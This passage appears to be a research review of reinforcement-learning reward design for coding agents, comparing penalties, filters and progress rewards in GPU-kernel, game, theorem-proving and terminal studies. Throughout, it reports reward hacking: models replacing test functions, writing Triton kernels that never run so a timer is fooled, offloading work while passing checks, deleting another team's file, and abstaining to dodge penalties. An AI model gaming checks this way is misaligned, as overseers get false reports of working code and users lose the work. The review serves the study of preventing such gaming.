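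One possible explanation is that a program's advantage depends on the rewards of the others in its group. A tampering program that is the only one of 16 to pass gets an advantage of +3.87. If eight honest programs also pass, the tampering program gets +0.88. The update still reinforces tampering, but much less, and it reinforces each of the eight honest programs just as strongly.

### Partial credit didn't remove the incentive

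The December study compares penalties with discarding but tests neither against a dense reward for progress, so it can't show whether a penalty works better than such a reward.

In one experiment in the follow-up, Wong and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with 3.0 times the share of tests passed. With or without detectors, tampering took over slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant, and the final amount of tampering hardly changed.

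The hint made the first tampering programs less attractive, because honest programs with partial credit raised the group average. But tampering remained the easiest way to get a full score. An honest program that passes 70% of its tests earns 2.6 under this reward, while a program with its own test function can report that every test passed and earn 3.5. The hint only narrows this gap, whereas a penalty removes the extra reward for tampering. Calculating the hint from tests that the program can't replace would avoid the problem, but using those tests would also remove the flaw that allows tampering.

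Tampering occurred in only 0.09% of answers at the start, so a penalty had almost nothing to act on. But tampering could grow to 79%, and the penalty mattered mainly because it stopped that growth. This complicates the earlier argument about frequency, because a penalty can be important even if the behaviour it targets is rare before training, provided the rest of the reward favours that behaviour.

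### Cheating in released models

Qwen3-4B is very small by the standards of late 2026, but far more capable models also cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The test's definition of cheating includes more than tampering with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

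The table combines rates from Gray Swan with rates from the tracker that appeared in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
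| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ widely even between models from the same developer. The test covers only finished models, so it can't show which training signals caused the differences. A low rate could come from penalties for cheating or from training tasks that left fewer flaws to exploit.

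## In direct comparisons, did blocking shortcuts help more than positive rewards?

A model can cheat by replacing the test function. It can also write a correct program that passes every legitimate test but does almost none of the intended work. Both problems occur when models are trained to write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), and researchers in that field have tried blocking shortcuts as well as rewarding better work.

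The models write kernels, small programs that run calculations on a GPU. Each task provides a working version in PyTorch, a neural network library, and the model has to write a faster version with the same output. The studies below use Triton, a Python-like language for writing kernels, and KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. Its Level 1 tasks consist of a single operation. Level 2 tasks chain several operations, which a model can often make faster by fusing them into one kernel that doesn't have to store intermediate results.

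### Kernels that never run and kernels that hardly matter

*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways models fail at this task. The first is reward hacking. In one example, the model wrote a Triton kernel but never called it, and the program looked very fast because it skipped the real calculation in the mode the timer used. The second is what the paper calls lazy optimization, where the model writes a working kernel for a trivial part of the task, such as a sum, and leaves the rest to PyTorch. In one such program, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of GPU time, compared with 86.15% for the model's kernels in a good program.

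Their basic reward was

R = C + C × speedup

where C is 1 for a correct program and 0 for any other, and the speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the program's, capped at 3. A correct program that is no faster than PyTorch earns 2. A program that skips its work and fools the timer could earn as much as 4. To prevent this, the training environment records which Triton kernels actually run, and a program that runs none counts as incorrect. This is a hard check of the kind that marks a program as failed.

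Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had first been trained to imitate GPT-5's solutions to 8,000 tasks. It made 16 attempts per task, with up to three rounds of revision in each. They measured Fast@1, the share of programs that are correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, and Fast@1.2, the share that are correct and at least 1.2 times as fast. They applied the check in every evaluation, including those of models trained without it.

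Fast@1 on Level 2 stopped improving after about 50 steps without the check in training. Adding the check kept Fast@1 rising, but Fast@1.2 levelled off after about 100 steps. The model was learning to write more correct kernels that saved little time. Blocking fake kernels was therefore necessary for useful training, but the check had no effect on lazy programs because they do run a kernel.

### Paying for the share of runtime

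Liu and colleagues first suspected that unstable training was limiting the model's performance. They discarded samples whose probabilities differed too much between the software that generates programs and the software that trains the model. This made training steadier but did not raise the limit on Fast@1.2.

They then changed the reward. Coverage is the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels:

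coverage = time in the model's kernels / total GPU time

R = C + C × speedup + C × coverage

They also added a filter, which keeps each sample for training with probability

(coverage − 0.3) / 0.1, limited to between 0 and 1

The filter drops every sample with coverage below 0.3, keeps half of those at 0.35, and keeps every sample at 0.4 or above. A variant that kept everything above 0.3 did worse than this gradual filter but better than training without coverage.

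A hypothetical group of 16 programs shows why the reward might need the filter. Eight are incorrect, seven are lazy, and one fuses most of the task and runs 1.3 times as fast as PyTorch. Liu and colleagues compare each reward with the mean of the others in the group and do not divide the difference by the spread.

| Program | Number | Reward without coverage | Advantage | Reward with coverage | Advantage |
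|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 8 | 0.00 | −1.09 | 0.00 | −1.14 |
| Lazy | 7 | 2.00 | +1.05 | 2.00 | +0.99 |
| Fused | 1 | 2.30 | +1.37 | 3.16 | +2.23 |

The coverage reward raises the fused program's advantage by more than half. But the seven lazy programs still have a combined advantage of 6.9, about three times the fused program's, so the update mostly reinforces the lazy programs. The filter acts as a second hard check and removes all seven from training. The successful recipe therefore combines a positive reward with a filter that blocks shortcuts.

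The next table gives results on Level 2. The last two columns use a harder standard, in which PyTorch's own compiler has already fused what it can.

| Model | Fast@1 | Fast@1.2 | Fast@1, compiled PyTorch | Fast@1.2, compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 5.6% | not given | not given |
| Dr. Kernel, 8B | 46.0% | 20.0% | 20.6% | 0.8% |
| Dr. Kernel, 14B | 49.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 1.9% |
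| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 26.7% | 20.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 22.1% | 3.6% |

The rise in Fast@1.2 from 5.6% to 20.0% comes from the whole training procedure, including the check. Training curves show that Fast@1.2 rose well above its earlier limit only after Liu and colleagues added the coverage reward and the filter that drops lazy programs. Some curves show the effect of adding the reward first and the filter second, but the paper gives no final score for the reward alone, and no run uses the filter without the reward. The results therefore can't show whether the reward or the filter helped more.

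Most of the programs that beat ordinary PyTorch by 20% did not beat compiled PyTorch by that much. Lazy programs rarely beat compiled PyTorch at all, so training against it might remove much of their reward without an added hint or penalty. It would also make success much rarer, and Liu and colleagues used it only for evaluation.

### What the coverage reward does to slow kernels

A kernel can also increase its share of the runtime by being slow. Let T be PyTorch's running time, g the time spent in the model's kernels, and r the time spent in the rest of the program. Below the cap on speedup, a correct program earns

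R = 1 + T/(r + g) + g/(r + g) = 1 + (T + g)/(r + g)

When r is well below T, as it is when the model has replaced most of the task, a larger g lowers the reward because slowing the kernel down loses more reward for speed than it gains for coverage. This supports Liu and colleagues' argument that the speed term keeps the model from using inefficient code to increase coverage.

In a lazy program, however, r nearly equals T, because PyTorch still does almost all the work. The reward is then about 2 for any value of g. A trivial kernel that wasted enough time to reach 40% coverage would pass the filter and lose almost no reward. The rise in Fast@1.2 suggests that the trained models did not write many such kernels, but the reward still allows them.

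A designer could also write this reward as a penalty on the share of runtime left to PyTorch, as with the laziness detector in 2048. The coverage term adds a way to tell a lazy kernel from a substantial one when both are correct.

Leaving some work to PyTorch can also be sensible. In one of the good programs, the model fused most operations but left a convolution, a common operation in image processing, to PyTorch. It had tried to write its own convolution during training, but a small model can seldom match the standard version, which engineers have heavily optimised. Liu and colleagues think this difficulty is one cause of lazy optimization. A program that leaves the convolution to PyTorch can still earn a graded reward for coverage, but it would break a rule against all PyTorch calculations.

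### A required marker

*AutoTriton* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, shows what happens when the rule checks too little. Its 8-billion-parameter model received a training reward of 1 for a program that passed its tests and looked like Triton code, and 0 for anything else. A simple rule-based check decided whether a program looked like Triton code. The researchers measured the check's effect by counting programs without the line "@triton.jit", which has to appear above every Triton kernel.

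| Model | Without the marker, 166 TritonBench-T tasks | Without the marker, 100 KernelBench Level 1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66 | 10 |
| After imitation | 4 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, tests only | 18 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning, tests and rule | 5 | 6 |

Imitating worked examples had almost removed the fault. Reinforcement learning with tests alone brought it back, because ordinary PyTorch code passes the tests and is easier to write. The rule prevented most of that increase.

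The model could still satisfy the rule without doing the work. It sometimes put the marker above a kernel that the program never called. Other times, it wrote a kernel for an easy step, such as setting negative numbers to zero, and left the convolution to PyTorch. Without the imitation stage, reward hacking was severe even though the reward kept rising.

When Liu and colleagues tested the released AutoTriton model with their own check, about 10% of its Level 1 programs were hacks, compared with 1.7% for their 14-billion-parameter model. On Level 2, 30.6% of AutoTriton's programs matched PyTorch's speed, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast. The models differ in their training data, rewards, and checks, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a better check.

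### Blocking partial work as well

*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter check. A rule-based program checks that the code actually calls kernels and doesn't leave calculations to PyTorch. A large language model then judges whether the kernel does what the task requires. If either finds a fault, the rewards for correctness and speed are both zero.

They also applied the check to finished models. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one of ten programs passed the tests, then the share on which at least one passed both the tests and the check.

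| Model | Level 1, tests alone | Level 1, with check | Level 2, tests alone | Level 2, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25% | 23% | 56% | 0% |
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL before reinforcement learning | 60% | 54% | 67% | 13% |
| TritonRL after reinforcement learning | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

AutoTriton's score on Level 2 falls from 94% to 1%, so almost all of its apparent success depended on PyTorch doing some of the computation. Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause, because the untrained Qwen3-8B also falls from 56% to 0%. The check is far stricter than the one in *Dr. Kernel*, which accepts any program that runs a Triton kernel. Woo and colleagues reject lazy optimization, whereas Liu and colleagues accept it but give a higher reward for better optimization.

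On Level 1, training with the strict check raised the share of tasks solved honestly by 24 points and shrank the gap between the two ways of scoring from six points to three. On Level 2, both scores rose by ten points, leaving a gap of 54 points. This model had trained only on tasks like those in Level 1, but training on Level 2 tasks instead gave a lower honest score of 16%. Woo and colleagues suggest that honest successes on those tasks were too rare to give much training signal. A strict check can therefore leave most groups without an update on hard problems.

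They also varied the positive rewards while keeping the check in place. When every part of an answer received the same mixture of correctness and speed rewards, the Level 1 score ranged from 65% to 75%, depending on the mixture. Rewarding the model's written plan for speed and its code for correctness raised the score to 78%. How the positive rewards were assigned therefore still mattered after the check had removed the shortcut, although the gain over the best uniform mixture was only three tasks.

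Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ascend Triton Kernel Generation*, combine a strict check with rewards for progress. They train a 35-billion-parameter agent to write kernels for Huawei's Ascend processors. Before a program runs, the check rejects it if it has no kernel, never calls its kernel, uses the kernel for only part of the calculation, or uses it only to copy data. Programs that pass can earn rewards for compiling, the share of tests passed, and speed.

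The agent works over many turns, which the trainer divides into segments. The reward for each segment is half the final score plus half the change in score during that segment, so it falls if the agent breaks a working kernel and rises if it repairs one. On Level 1, the model wrote 73 correct programs out of 100 with this method, compared with 66 under GRPO using only the final score. On Level 2, it wrote 35 with the method and 19 under GRPO. The number of programs at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch hardly changed, from 23 to 22 on Level 1 and from 2 to 3 on Level 2.

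The progress reward may have helped the model write correct kernels, but the method also trained it to summarise its own history when the context grew too long. The ablation table doesn't separate these two changes because it varies only the agent's tools and reference material. With these alone, an untrained model wrote 71 correct programs on Level 1 and 34 on Level 2. Zhou and colleagues treat that test as separate from their main comparison, but the scores are so close to the trained model's that the benefit of the reward is uncertain.

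### Removing each signal in turn

The kernel experiments never remove a penalty and a hint separately from the same system. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, do this with CodeVision, a model that answers questions about images and writes code to rotate, flip or crop them. Its reward is

R = outcome + 1.0 × strategy − 0.5 × penalties

The model earns the strategy reward for using the tools a task requires. For cropping, it earns the reward whenever it selects an area closer to the right one than its best earlier attempt. Penalties apply when the model takes too many turns, answers correctly after cropping the wrong part of the image, or rotates or flips an image that needed no tools.

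The table shows the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on six tests. The first four use rotated or flipped images of text and charts. V* tests perception of small details, and MVToolBench requires using several tools in sequence.

| Training | Text, rotated | Text, flipped | Charts, rotated | Charts, flipped | V* | MVToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 17.0 | 23.4 | 19.5 | 74.6 | 18.1 |
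| Imitation only | 57.0 | 35.8 | 23.2 | 20.9 | 71.7 | 26.6 |
| Full reward | 72.3 | 67.4 | 30.8 | 30.1 | 83.7 | 60.1 |
| Without the strategy reward | 60.9 | 61.5 | 24.6 | 28.9 | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| Without the penalties | 68.3 | 66.3 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 71.2 | 55.9 |

Removing the strategy reward hurt performance more than removing the penalties on both text tests and on MVToolBench, but less on both chart tests and on V*. The average losses were close, at 6.6 points without the strategy reward and 5.7 without the penalties. The table doesn't report variation between runs, so we can't tell from it whether the difference is real. The two signals also had different weights, and other weights might have reversed the order.

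The penalties were partly meant to stop the model from exploiting the strategy reward. Without them, it could try every rotation in turn to collect the reward for the right one, or keep adjusting a crop after it already knew the answer. In one case, it turned an image upright, kept rotating it and then got the question wrong. Similar behaviour may explain why the score on V* fell to 71.2, below that of the untrained model. CodeVision was never trained with both the penalties and the strategy reward removed, so the table can't show how useful the penalties would be without a strategy reward to exploit.

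*ATLAS* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar interaction in another visual model. The model can insert special words into its reasoning that stand for operations such as drawing a line or marking a region. Training rewards the use of these words in correct answers and penalises overuse. With the full reward, the model averaged 51.3% on BLINK, a set of visual puzzles.

| Signal removed | Type | BLINK average |
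|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.3% |
| Correct answer format | Reward | 50.0% |
| Excessive length | Penalty | 49.2% |
| Overuse of special words | Penalty | 47.0% |

Removing either penalty did more harm than removing the format reward. Without the overuse penalty, the model used up to 18.7 special words per answer, apparently to collect the reward for using them. But the experiment didn't include a run without that usage reward. Without it, the model might have had no reason to overuse the words, and the overuse penalty, the most valuable in the table, might have been unnecessary.

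### Harmful commands

A penalty has a clearer advantage when the fault doesn't affect success. Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, in which an agent completes tasks by running real commands in an isolated computer environment. A rule flagged destructive commands, such as deleting whole directories or dropping a database. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with the outcome reward alone and five times with the outcome reward plus a penalty for flagged commands. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

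| Training | Tasks solved | Harmful commands per episode | Productive actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 3.71 ± 0.52 | about 4 |
| With the penalty | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 0.66 ± 0.63 | about 13 |

Harmful commands fell by 82%, and the agent took about three times as many productive actions. Li and Shi's full method also gives credit for approved actions, so the penalty may not account for all of that increase.

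They describe task success as equal, but the evidence for this is weak. With five runs each and such large variation, a rough 95% interval for the penalty's effect on success extends from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 7. The model solved so few tasks that a loss near 12 points would leave it solving almost none. The fall in harmful commands is many times larger than its uncertainty, so five runs were enough to establish it.

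The comparison also favours the penalty because the outcome reward contained no information about harmful commands, while the experiment measured exactly what the penalty targeted. The result shows that a penalty can teach a rule that the tests don't check. Li and Shi did not include a reward for safe alternatives, such as backing up files before changing them, so we don't know whether the penalty would have beaten one.

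### What a fair comparison needs

No one seems to have published an experiment that compares penalties for lazy or greedy play with hints for progress when a model writes whole strategies for a game or a planning problem. The kernel studies are the closest match. A kernel that never runs resembles the constant function in 2048, and a kernel that replaces only one trivial step resembles a strategy that stops after a small gain. But the most successful changes in these studies combine a hint with either a filter or a new way of handling long histories.

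A fair test in the game 2048 would give four versions of the same model the same outcome reward for winning throughout training, to avoid the inaction trap. One version would have only that reward, one would add a penalty for constant functions, one would add a hint reward for reaching a certain tile, and one would add both. The version with both would show whether the penalty improves play or only limits exploitation of the hint, which neither CodeVision nor ATLAS can show.

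The penalty and the hint also need similar effects on the rewards within a group. If a share f of programs receives a signal of size b, that signal adds a variance of

b² × f × (1 − f)

Suppose that 40% of programs are constant functions and 5% reach the 512 tile. A penalty of 0.5 for constant functions adds a variance of 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.06. A hint of 0.5 for reaching the tile adds 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.012, about a fifth as much. The hint would have to be about 1.12 to match the penalty. If a win earns 1, that is more than the reward for winning.

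Increasing the hint wouldn't fix the difference in frequency either. In groups of eight programs, the penalty would create differences in reward in 98% of groups, and the hint in only 34%. It would be better to choose a tile that about 40% of the untrained model's programs reach. A penalty of 0.5 and a hint of 0.5 would then start with the same variance and affect the same share of groups. These shares will change as the model learns, so researchers would need to record them throughout training. The two detectors should also have similar error rates, since the tampering experiments showed how much a penalty's success can depend on its detector.

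The same problem can arise within a single score that combines penalties and rewards. The format reward in Chen and colleagues' *COBALT*, for instance, penalises incorrect layout and repeated text but also gives a bonus for longer reasoning. Removing the whole term would show whether it helped overall, but not which part mattered.

Several runs are necessary because training results vary. Li and Shi saw dramatic speed-ups in single runs with a progress hint, but only a modest advantage remained over five runs. The number of runs should depend on the size of the effect that matters. If success rates vary between runs by seven points, as in the TerminalBench test, five runs per version can miss a ten-point difference about half the time. Reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about thirty runs per version.

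## How can a penalty trap a model in another poor strategy?

A penalty can remove the behaviour it targets and still leave the model with a poor strategy. When training makes a behaviour less likely, most of the lost probability goes to unpenalised behaviours that were already common. The model may then take a different shortcut, make a superficial attempt such as AutoTriton's unused kernels, or make no attempt at all.

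### From lazy to greedy

Suppose a model writes three kinds of program for 2048: lazy ones that always move in the same direction, greedy ones that take the largest merge, and thorough ones that plan ahead. They make up 60%, 39% and 1% of its attempts and earn average rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each strategy as one option with its own score, like the tokens in the earlier example. If the optimiser compares each reward with the mean, the average push on a strategy's score is

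push = share × (reward − mean reward)

The mean reward is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.385. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every lazy program lowers the mean to −0.215.

| Strategy | Share | Reward | Push | Reward with penalty | Push with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 60% | 0.3 | −0.051 | −0.7 | −0.291 |
| Greedy | 39% | 0.5 | +0.045 | 0.5 | +0.279 |
| Thorough | 1% | 1.0 | +0.006 | 1.0 | +0.012 |

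Thorough programs earn twice as much reward as greedy ones, but they are so rare that even without the penalty, training pushes the model toward the greedy strategy 7 times as strongly as toward the thorough one. The penalty doubles the push toward the thorough strategy but multiplies the push toward the greedy one by six, so the ratio rises from 7 to 23.

A larger penalty increases the lead further. If m is the mean reward, the lead is

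(0.39 / 0.01) × (0.5 − m) / (1.0 − m)

As the penalty lowers m, the second fraction approaches 1, so the higher reward for thorough programs matters less. The lead is 36-fold at a penalty of 10 and has a limit of 39, the ratio of the two shares.

GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which the penalty increases from 0.12 to 0.60. In large groups, the push towards the greedy strategy then rises only from 0.39 to 0.47, while the push towards the thorough one falls from 0.053 to 0.020. Under GRPO, the penalty therefore increases the greedy strategy's lead and also weakens the push towards the best strategy.

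The next table shows the shares after ten average updates with a step size of 1, without dividing by the spread. The last column leaves out the penalty, so it measures only how well the programs play.

| Training | Lazy | Greedy | Thorough | Average reward from play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 36% | 62% | 1.1% | 0.43 |
| With the penalty | 5% | 94% | 0.5% | 0.49 |

The penalty has nearly removed the lazy programs, and the model plays better than it would have without the penalty. But thorough programs are now half as common as at the start. Their score rose, but the greedy strategy's rose much faster. The greedy strategy also becomes more common without the penalty, but the penalty speeds up its takeover.

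### Why training can then stall

Once the lazy programs have gone, the model can improve only by writing thorough programs more often. In a favourable case, greedy and thorough programs split the lazy programs' probability in proportion to their shares, and thorough programs rise to 0.01 / 0.40 = 2.5% of attempts. Only 1 − 0.975⁸ = 18% of groups of eight then contain a thorough program. In the other 82%, every program is greedy and gets the same reward, so the group produces no update. If the share of thorough programs is 0.5%, as in the table above, only 4% of groups contain one.

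With exact gradients, training would still find the best strategy. At a share of 2.5%, the push towards the thorough strategy is 0.025 × 0.975 × 0.5 = 0.012, and it stays above zero as long as the share does. A small shift towards thorough programs always raises the expected reward, so the greedy strategy isn't strictly a local optimum here. It becomes a trap because the trainer estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. If a task comes up 20 times in training, the model writes 160 programs for it, and at a share of 0.5% there is a 45% chance that none of them is thorough. If one does appear in a group of greedy programs, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, so a few such samples could start shifting the model towards the thorough strategy again.

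This calculation also ignores the code that real programs share. A greedy function that copies the board and tries each move already contains parts of a planner, so practice writing greedy programs might help the model learn to write planners.

Faulty tests could trap the model even with exact gradients. If the tests wrongly reject half of the thorough programs and give them 0, thorough programs earn 0.5 on average, the same as greedy ones, so training no longer favours them. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a report on training models for mathematics and code, describes an experiment with tests that rejected correct programs. The model's score stopped improving below the level it could otherwise reach. The researchers suspect that the model had discarded correct algorithms and then lacked them on later problems, but they measured only the score.

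### Doing nothing

For an agent that acts over many steps, the easiest way to avoid a penalty is often to stop acting. Suppose an attempt has probability s of earning an outcome reward of 1 and contains f faults on average, each penalized by λ. Acting then earns s − λf on average, and doing nothing earns 0. Without the outcome reward, acting can never earn more than doing nothing. Even with it, acting earns more only if s is greater than λf. If the agent succeeds in 2% of attempts, commits a fault in half of them and loses 0.1 for each fault, acting earns an average of 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, which is less than it would earn by doing nothing.

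GRPO would quickly reinforce stopping immediately. Suppose that all eight attempts in a group fail, but three stop immediately and lose nothing, while the other five each lose 0.5 for a fault. The three that stopped get an advantage of +1.29, and the five that tried get −0.77.

Li and Shi compared five training signals on theorem proving in Lean, with three runs per signal on a 30-billion-parameter model. Before training, they wrote down the easiest way for the model to exploit each signal. They noted that a model penalized for proof steps that cause an error could most easily avoid the penalty by attempting no steps.

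| Signal | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| Credit for any valid proof step | 0 of 3 |
| Credit for reducing the number of remaining goals | 0 of 3 |
| The same credit, but only if the proof eventually succeeds | 0 of 3 |
| Penalty for steps that cause an error | 3 of 3 |
| The same penalty, plus credit for good steps | 2 of 3 |

Even giving credit for any valid step worked better than the penalty, although a model could earn that credit with pointless steps. A model that keeps writing steps will sometimes finish a proof. When Li and Shi combined the penalty with credit, one of three runs reached full success and the other two collapsed.

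Five of the six runs with the penalty collapsed and none of the nine without it did, which is a fairly clear pattern, though Li and Shi warn that the exact scores are noisy. It is less clear that inaction caused every collapse. A success rate near zero doesn't show what the model was doing instead, and models of this size had also become unstable in three of five runs with only an outcome reward. The comparison also has no runs that combine the penalty with only an outcome reward, so it can't show whether that reward would have been enough to prevent the collapse.

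Another of their experiments simulated an airline's customer service desk in the style of the τ-bench benchmark. The reward depended on whether the agent made the right change for the customer under the airline's policy. Li and Shi added general rules about the order of actions, such as confirming before making a change. These rules had little to do with success, and within a few iterations the agent fell into the inaction trap, since it could avoid breaking the confirmation rule by never making a change.

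Rules drawn from the airline's own procedures did not cause this collapse. For example, one required the agent to look up a reservation before changing it, which it had to do anyway to make a correct change. Li and Shi also phased these rules out early in training, so the better choice of rules may not be the only reason the collapse didn't occur. Another set of rules prohibited particular mistakes, such as changing a basic-economy ticket. With these rules, the training reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 over 20 iterations, compared with a rise from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone. The rules could exclude forbidden changes but could not identify which permitted change the customer wanted.

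Li and Shi also had the model criticise its own attempts. Its criticism predicted failures much better than the rules about particular mistakes did, with an F1 score (which combines missed failures and false alarms) of 0.63 against 0.23. But when they used the criticism as a training signal, the reward fell from 0.01 to zero.

### Why punishing wrong answers can still work

Negative-only training succeeded in mathematics, without these collapses, because the model could avoid the penalty only by answering correctly. Zhu and colleagues punished every wrong answer, even a blank one. In Li and Shi's theorem-proving runs, however, the model could avoid the penalty by not attempting a proof.

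*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an experiment that added such a safe option to questions with numerical answers. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one scored −λ, and "I don't know" scored 0. If the model is right with probability p, answering scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if λ is below p/(1 − p). Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time, so the threshold was 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. It said "I don't know" to 2% of the test problems.

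| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering breaks even | "I don't know" after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of the threshold) | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.88 (0.8 times the threshold) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times the threshold) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (4 times the threshold) | 90% | at least 99% in both runs |

With a penalty of 2.93, answering initially lost 0.18 on average, but the model kept answering. This is possible because accuracy also improves during training, and answering earns a positive average reward once the model is right more than 75% of the time. With a penalty of 9.38, that threshold rose to 90%, but the model's accuracy when it did answer reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other.

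Declining most questions was a sensible response to such a large penalty, but the model also declined every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. If it was right 95% of the time on those problems, answering would still have earned 0.95 − 0.05 × 9.38 = 0.48 on average. The model had learned to decline everything instead of choosing which questions to answer, so it gave up reward it could easily have earned.

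*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) explains why a model may not recover from this. The analysis treats the choice to answer as a switch with its own score v, so that the model answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function. The effect of v on the expected reward is proportional to

σ(v) × (1 − σ(v))

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Many trainers add a KL anchor, a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull is multiplied by the same factor. As answers become rare, both the reward and the anchor lose their effect on whether the model answers. The same problem applies to rare thorough programs in the 2048 example.

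*KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with a much smaller penalty. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than declining if the model is right more than half the time. The model declined too often early in training and did not recover, so it had little chance to become more accurate.

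An empty program is a safe option if the trainer penalizes only a particular fault, such as a forbidden import or a dangerous command, and the model rarely passes the tests. It is not safe if the trainer penalizes every program that fails its tests, including empty ones. In the 2048 example, the penalty for constant functions leaves greedy programs as the safe option. That trap is milder than inaction because greedy programs are at least better than lazy ones.

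### One penalty after another

In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe how each penalty they added seemed to lead to a new fault. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write social media posts about news articles and rewarded it for posts that resembled popular past posts. By about step 100, all eight posts in a group were the same, just the article's title and a link. When they penalised posts that were too similar to each other, the model stopped writing identical posts but began to repeat phrases within a post. They penalised that as well, and as the penalties accumulated, the model began to copy its own instructions instead of writing a post.

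A typical post earned between 0.1 and 0.8, while individual penalties ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 and could add up. The paper gives the original maximum total penalty as 0.85 in one passage and as 2.8, later reduced to 0.85, in another. Either total is more than a good post could earn. Krishnan and Evans conclude that the model learned to avoid penalties instead of seeking rewards, and that copying familiar text was the safest way to do so. They observed the copying, but their explanation is an interpretation, and it is incomplete because copying was itself penalised.

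Dividing by the spread of the rewards is a more likely cause of the identical posts than the one they suggest, which is that the model found identical posts safe because these produce no update. A zero update can't make anything more likely, since it leaves the model where it already is. Converging also didn't raise the model's average reward, which was 0.36 in their samples both early in training and when the posts were converging. In the later sample, the rewards ranged only from 0.35 to 0.38, yet after the division the two best posts would get an advantage of +1.51. The model could have kept learning from such tiny differences until its posts were all alike and no differences remained.

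### Penalties for length and extra turns

A length penalty can narrow a model's behaviour too early. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a simple version of GRPO, then repeated the training with a penalty for answers that ran into the last 4,000 tokens of the allowed length. The model reached about 55% on AIME 2024 without the penalty, but levelled off at 50% with it. Entropy was 1.2 to 1.4 without the penalty and 0.5 to 0.6 with it.

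He, Qu and colleagues interpret the lower score and lower entropy as a sign that the penalty made the model settle on short answers before it had explored enough ways of solving the problems. The fall in entropy fits this interpretation, but the difference in score amounts to only one and a half of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. They note that the same penalty works in DAPO, so the result may depend on the rest of their training method. The penalty was hardly necessary in their setting, because without it the average answer shrank from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 in the first 1,000 steps.

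A penalty can concentrate probability on one alternative if that alternative is already much more common than the rest, as in the 2048 example. But penalties don't always reduce variety, since negative-only training kept entropy high in mathematics.

In *ReflexiCoder*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about penalties for extra turns in coding. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a program, then review and revise it for up to a fixed number of rounds. They argue that a penalty that grows steadily with each round can encourage a model to stop too early when it is stuck on a faulty program. They tested training with and without their own penalty but did not compare it with one that grows steadily, so their experiments don't test this argument.

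Their penalty multiplies the main part of the reward by a factor P. The first five rounds are free, so P is 1. After k further rounds, with their settings,

P = e^(−0.05k) × (1 − 0.1 × sin(πk/2)) / (1 + 0.1k²)

The sine term is meant to make the penalty less regular and encourage the model to explore. But P still falls with each extra round, from 0.78 for one to 0.65, 0.50, 0.31 and then 0.20 for five. If a steadily growing penalty does cause early stopping, this one should too.

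Because the penalty P multiplies the reward, it also shrinks the negative reward for failed attempts. If a program never improves and never passes its tests, the main part of its reward is −0.25 after five rounds but −0.05 after ten, if the limit allows that many. The penalty therefore gives the model an incentive to keep going without fixing anything, which is the opposite of its purpose.

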